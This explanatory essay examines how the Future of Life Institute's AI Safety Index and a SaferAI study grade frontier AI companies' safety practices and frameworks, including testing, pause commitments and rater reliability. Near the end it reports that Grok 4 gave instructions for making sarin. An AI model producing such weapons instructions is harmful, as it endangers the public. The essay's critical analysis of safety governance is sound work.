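Few people read system cards and safety frameworks closely, so some outside groups read them and grade what they find. The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index covers topics from weapons tests to whistleblowing policies. A study by SaferAI, a nonprofit that works on AI risk management, scores only the safety frameworks. Neither group set out to establish whether a company was right about a particular model, though readers could easily mistake a C+ or a 34% for a judgment on that.

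### How the index arrives at a grade

The institute's staff choose indicators and gather evidence on each company. Most of the evidence comes from the company's own publications, and some from the press and publicly available safety tests. Staff also send each company a survey on subjects companies rarely discuss in public, such as outside testing and the internal use of new models.

A panel of outside experts then reads the evidence. Each reviewer uses fixed standards to give letter grades in the domains they know best, and decides how much each indicator should count. The institute converts the grades to numbers (an A is 4.0 and a B is 3.0), averages the reviewers' grades in each domain, and then averages the six domains.

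The winter edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) includes the domain scores as numbers, so a reader can follow a grade through. Anthropic came first in every domain:

| Domain | Indicators | Examples | Anthropic's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | 6 | Tests for dangerous capabilities, trials with human participants, outside testing | 3.18 |
| Current harms | 7 | Scores on public safety tests, watermarking, privacy | 2.43 |
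| Safety frameworks | 4 | How the company identifies, analyses, treats and governs risks | 2.65 |
| Existential safety | 4 | Plans for controlling future systems, safety research | 1.22 |
| Governance and accountability | 4 | Legal structure, whistleblowing policy | 2.82 |
| Information sharing | 10 | Incident reporting, positions on legislation | 3.74 |

The six scores average 2.67, just below the 2.7 needed for a B-, so Anthropic got a C+. Without the existential safety domain, which is about future systems that might match or exceed human abilities, its average would have been 2.96. Only the risk assessment and safety frameworks domains directly concern how developers decide whether a model has crossed a threshold, and together they make up a third of the overall grade. The 3.18 score is a better measure than the C+ of how carefully Anthropic tests its models.

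### Three editions

The Future of Life Institute published its first *AI Safety Index* in 2024, followed by editions in July 2025, December 2025 and July 2026. The July 2025 edition covered seven companies and 33 indicators. The July 2026 edition covered nine companies and 37 indicators, including new ones on safety incidents and military use. The table lists each company's grades in order of edition.

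| Company | Overall | Risk assessment | Safety frameworks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.64), C+ (2.67), C+ (2.66) | C+, B, C+ | C, C+, B- |
| OpenAI | C (2.10), C+ (2.31), C (2.28) | C, B, C+ | C, C+, C+ |
| Google DeepMind | C- (1.76), C (2.08), C (2.01) | C-, C+, C+ | D+, C+, C |
| Meta | D (1.06), D (1.10), D+ (1.32) | D, D, D+ | D+, D+, C- |
| xAI | D (1.23), D (1.17), F (0.65) | F, D, D- | D+, D+, D |

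OpenAI's grade fell from a C+ to a C in 2026, but its score dropped by only 0.03 points, which is too small to mean anything. The institute printed the new grade as a C in its table and a C+ in its text. xAI's fall was much larger. Reviewers found "gaping holes" in its testing, such as a lack of data on whether its models could do AI research. xAI had also stopped answering the survey.

The grades for risk assessment don't always follow the strength of the evidence. In summer 2025, the institute praised Anthropic for running the only biological risk trials with human participants, and the panel gave the company a C+. That winter, the institute criticised Anthropic for not including such a trial in its latest round of tests, and the panel gave it a B. The panel and other evidence had also changed, but someone who saw only the grades would probably assume that Anthropic ran the trial in the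 later round.

### What reviewers said about outside testing

In summer 2025, one reviewer had "very low confidence that dangerous capabilities are being detected in time", and companies' small investment in outside testing lowered that confidence further.

The winter survey gave the panel more information. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI all acknowledged limits on what outside testers could publish before a release, and Google DeepMind added that it paid its testers. Only the Chinese company Z.ai let testers publish their results without censorship. For 2026 the institute added questions about testers' financial and other ties to the companies, and found that OpenAI offered payment too. The limits on publishing seem more serious than the payments, because readers can take a tester's fee into account when they judge a published finding, but they can't judge one that the tester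 wasn't allowed to publish.

The 2026 panel concluded that almost no company had a truly independent review of its safety tests. One reviewer wrote that Anthropic had "no independent audit and minimal external footprint". METR had published three critical reviews of Anthropic's arguments by then, so that description is hard to explain unless the reviewer was counting only formal audits or only work on the newest model.

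Only OpenAI explained how outside testing fitted in with its internal use of new models, saying that the testing "was only completed after some period of broad internal use". The institute then urged OpenAI to assess the risks of internal use beforehand. It gave no such advice to Anthropic or Google DeepMind, which may well have also used new models widely in-house before outside testing was complete, without saying so. OpenAI still ranked first for risk assessment, so the disclosure apparently didn't lower its grade.

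### The charge of weakened promises to pause

The 2026 reviewers also accused Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta of weakening or dropping promises to pause if their models approached danger thresholds. One wrote that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board".

The charge is strongest against Anthropic, which replaced a promise to pause unilaterally with a promise to consider pausing, depending on what competitors do. But the earlier promise was never unconditional, because the 2025 policy already had an exception based on what competitors did.

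The reviewers pointed to a similar exception for OpenAI. OpenAI kept its rule about halting development at the Critical level, but the exception allows it not to follow that rule. The reviewers said that Google DeepMind had in effect voided the pause commitments in its earlier frameworks. They said only that Meta had backslid, which is too vague to check.

These conditions matter because if one company goes ahead without safeguards, the others can now cite that as a reason to relax theirs. The companies argue that a fixed threshold puts whoever respects it at a disadvantage, a point the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, made in 2025. By mid-2026 Anthropic and OpenAI had both endorsed the option of a pause, but only if the leading companies in several countries, including China, stopped together on terms everyone could verify.

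Stuart Russell, a computer scientist on the panel, went further in a statement published by the Future of Life Institute, saying that companies were planning to release new systems "even if it's demonstrably unsafe to do so". The evidence in the index shows that the companies have given themselves permission to do this, which is worrying, but it doesn't show that they plan to.

### SaferAI's scores for the frameworks

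*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 companies' frameworks on 65 criteria. All six authors worked at SaferAI when they did the research. They took their criteria from an earlier SaferAI paper, which had adapted practices from industries such as aviation and nuclear power.

A framework can score 0, 10, 25, 50, 75, 90 or 100% on each criterion, and a firm promise scores higher than a phrase like "may consider". The criteria fall into four groups: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them and governing the process. Each group counts for a quarter of the total, but the criteria within a group have different weights.

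Anthropic had the highest score, 34%, for the policy that covered Claude Opus 4. Its score for identifying risks shows where such a number comes from:

| Part | Anthropic's score | Weight | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known risks: 50% for covering them, 25% for justifying what it left out | 37.5% | 40% | 15.0 |
| Looking for unknown risks | 0% | 20% | 0 |
| Modelling how each risk could lead to harm | 28.5% | 40% | 11.4 |
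| Total | | | 26.4 |

Anthropic scored 26% for identifying risks, 21% for analysing them, 41% for treating them and 49% for governance, an average of 34%.

OpenAI came next with 33%, the median was 18%, and Cohere was last with 8%. The scores are low partly because Stelling and colleagues chose a standard they describe as aspirational. A company that copied its peers' best practice on every criterion would score only 54%.

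The findings on risk tolerance are more useful than the totals. A risk tolerance is the most risk a company will accept, ideally stated as a probability and an amount of harm, such as less than a 1% chance per year of more than $500 million in damage. No company stated one. Meta scored highest, at 22%, for describing the outcomes it wants to prevent. OpenAI puts figures on severe harm, but doesn't say how likely that harm would have to be before it stopped. The Future of Life Institute reported with its winter edition that Russell wants companies to prove that the yearly chance of losing control of AI is below one in a hundred million. Without a number, a company can call almost any risk "low" and nobody can show that it is wrong.

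Companies also scored poorly on outside checks. None scored above 25% on letting third parties vet its test methods. Anthropic got 75% for promising a roughly yearly outside review, but the review covers whether Anthropic followed its procedures, not whether they worked. All 12 companies scored zero on promising not to interfere with outside testers' findings.

That last criterion has so little weight that a company that made the promise in full would raise its total by less than 0.2 percentage points. The weight seems much too low, given that xAI deleted UK AISI's finding about Grok 4 from its model card.

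### How far the raters agree

The institute keeps its reviewers' individual grades confidential, so outsiders can't tell whether a C means that every reviewer gave a C or that some gave an A and others an F. In the winter edition, as few as three reviewers could decide a domain's grade.

DeepSeek's scores suggest that the grades are not very stable. The Chinese company scored 0.37, then 1.02, then 0.47 over the three editions, without publishing a safety framework at any point. The institute added background on Chinese regulation and two new reviewers for the winter edition, and it changed the panel again before the 2026 edition. These changes probably explain more of the swing than anything DeepSeek did.

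SaferAI is more open about its judgements. One researcher scored each criterion, two others reviewed the scores, and they discussed them until few disagreements remained. They published the quotations and reasoning behind all 780 scores, so a reader can dispute any of them. Small disagreements can still change the ranking. If they had scored Anthropic one step lower on its coverage of known risks, it would have lost 1.25 points, about the size of its lead over OpenAI.

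The two exercises also reached different results, even though the institute borrowed SaferAI's indicators for its safety frameworks domain. In September 2025, Google DeepMind revised its framework. The institute's panel liked that the new version covered manipulation and misalignment, and Google's grade for safety frameworks rose from D+ to C+. SaferAI lowered Google's scores on several criteria because the new version had vaguer thresholds and less detail about who makes decisions. It ranked Google just below Meta, while the panel put Google well ahead of Meta and almost level with OpenAI.

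Both views are reasonable. The panel rewarded Google for covering more risks, and SaferAI marked it down for promising less about each one. But a single grade doesn't show which of these the rater weighed more heavily, and someone who wanted to hold Google to its commitments would find SaferAI's list of changed sentences more useful than either score.

### What a grade can't show

Neither exercise involves testing models for dangerous capabilities or seeing companies' unpublished evidence. The institute acknowledges that it must assume official reports are truthful, and that it can't easily tell poor practice from poor disclosure. It also can't assess the protection of model weights, which was half the purpose of ASL-3, because companies publish so little about it.

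xAI is a good example of how far a score can be from the product. Stelling and colleagues gave it 31% for modelling risks, the second-highest score of the 12, because its framework sets out the steps by which someone might use AI to make a biological or chemical weapon. Around the time xAI published that framework, Grok 4 was still giving instructions for making sarin. SaferAI scored what xAI had written, and could do so correctly without learning anything about whether its filters worked.

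The index covers only one flagship model per company, so it can also miss the model that raised a concern. In winter 2025 it covered Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, but Google's early warning about weapons was for Gemini 2.5 Deep Think. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) advises companies that buy AI to treat the grades as a guide to how a supplier governs itself, and to ask separately for current test results.

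### The raters' own interests

The Future of Life Institute campaigns on AI safety as well as grading developers. When it released the summer 2025 edition, its president, Max Tegmark, said that legally binding safety standards were "the only solution". Axios noted that several of the 2026 reviewers share the institute's concerns about advanced AI. One of them, Sneha Revanur, founded Encode, whose general counsel had publicly criticised OpenAI's position in the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex that February.

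The institute's views also affect what it measures. One indicator is whether a company has endorsed the institute's statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe. Another is whether the company answered the institute's survey. If reviewers weighted all the indicators in that domain equally, these two could change an overall grade by at most about 0.14 points, which is small but more than the change that made OpenAI lose its C+.

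None of this makes the grades wrong. The panel, not the institute's staff, writes them, and the reviewers' main complaints about vague thresholds and weak outside checks match SaferAI's findings. SaferAI also has a conflict of interest, which it disclosed in the study, because it helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third in its ranking.

### How companies responded

Mistral, the French company that came last in 2026, told Axios that the index penalises developers who release their models' weights. It argued that its customers can add their own safety controls, and that open models are a check on a few companies deciding in private what is safe. This argument has some merit, since UK AISI can test an open model without asking permission. But releasing weights did not excuse Mistral's failure to publish the safety framework it had promised at the Seoul summit in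 2024.

Tegmark told Axios that the survey was "already having an impact in internal discussions" at the companies, and that more than half of them were now answering it. Three of seven companies answered in summer 2025, five of eight that winter, and five of nine in 2026.

Stelling and colleagues cite four works as evidence that companies respond to public ratings. One, evidently cited by mistake, is a study of contraceptive knowledge among teenagers in Nigeria. The others are about corporate reputation in general, so they provide little evidence about AI companies.

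The best evidence of the institute's influence concerns whistleblowing. In summer 2025, the institute advised Anthropic to publish its full whistleblowing policy, as OpenAI had done. By that winter, Anthropic had shared details and promised a public version, and by the next summer it had published one. Anthropic might have published it anyway.

The companies were less responsive about capability thresholds. In December 2025, the institute asked Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind to make their thresholds measurable, and seven months later it asked all three again.
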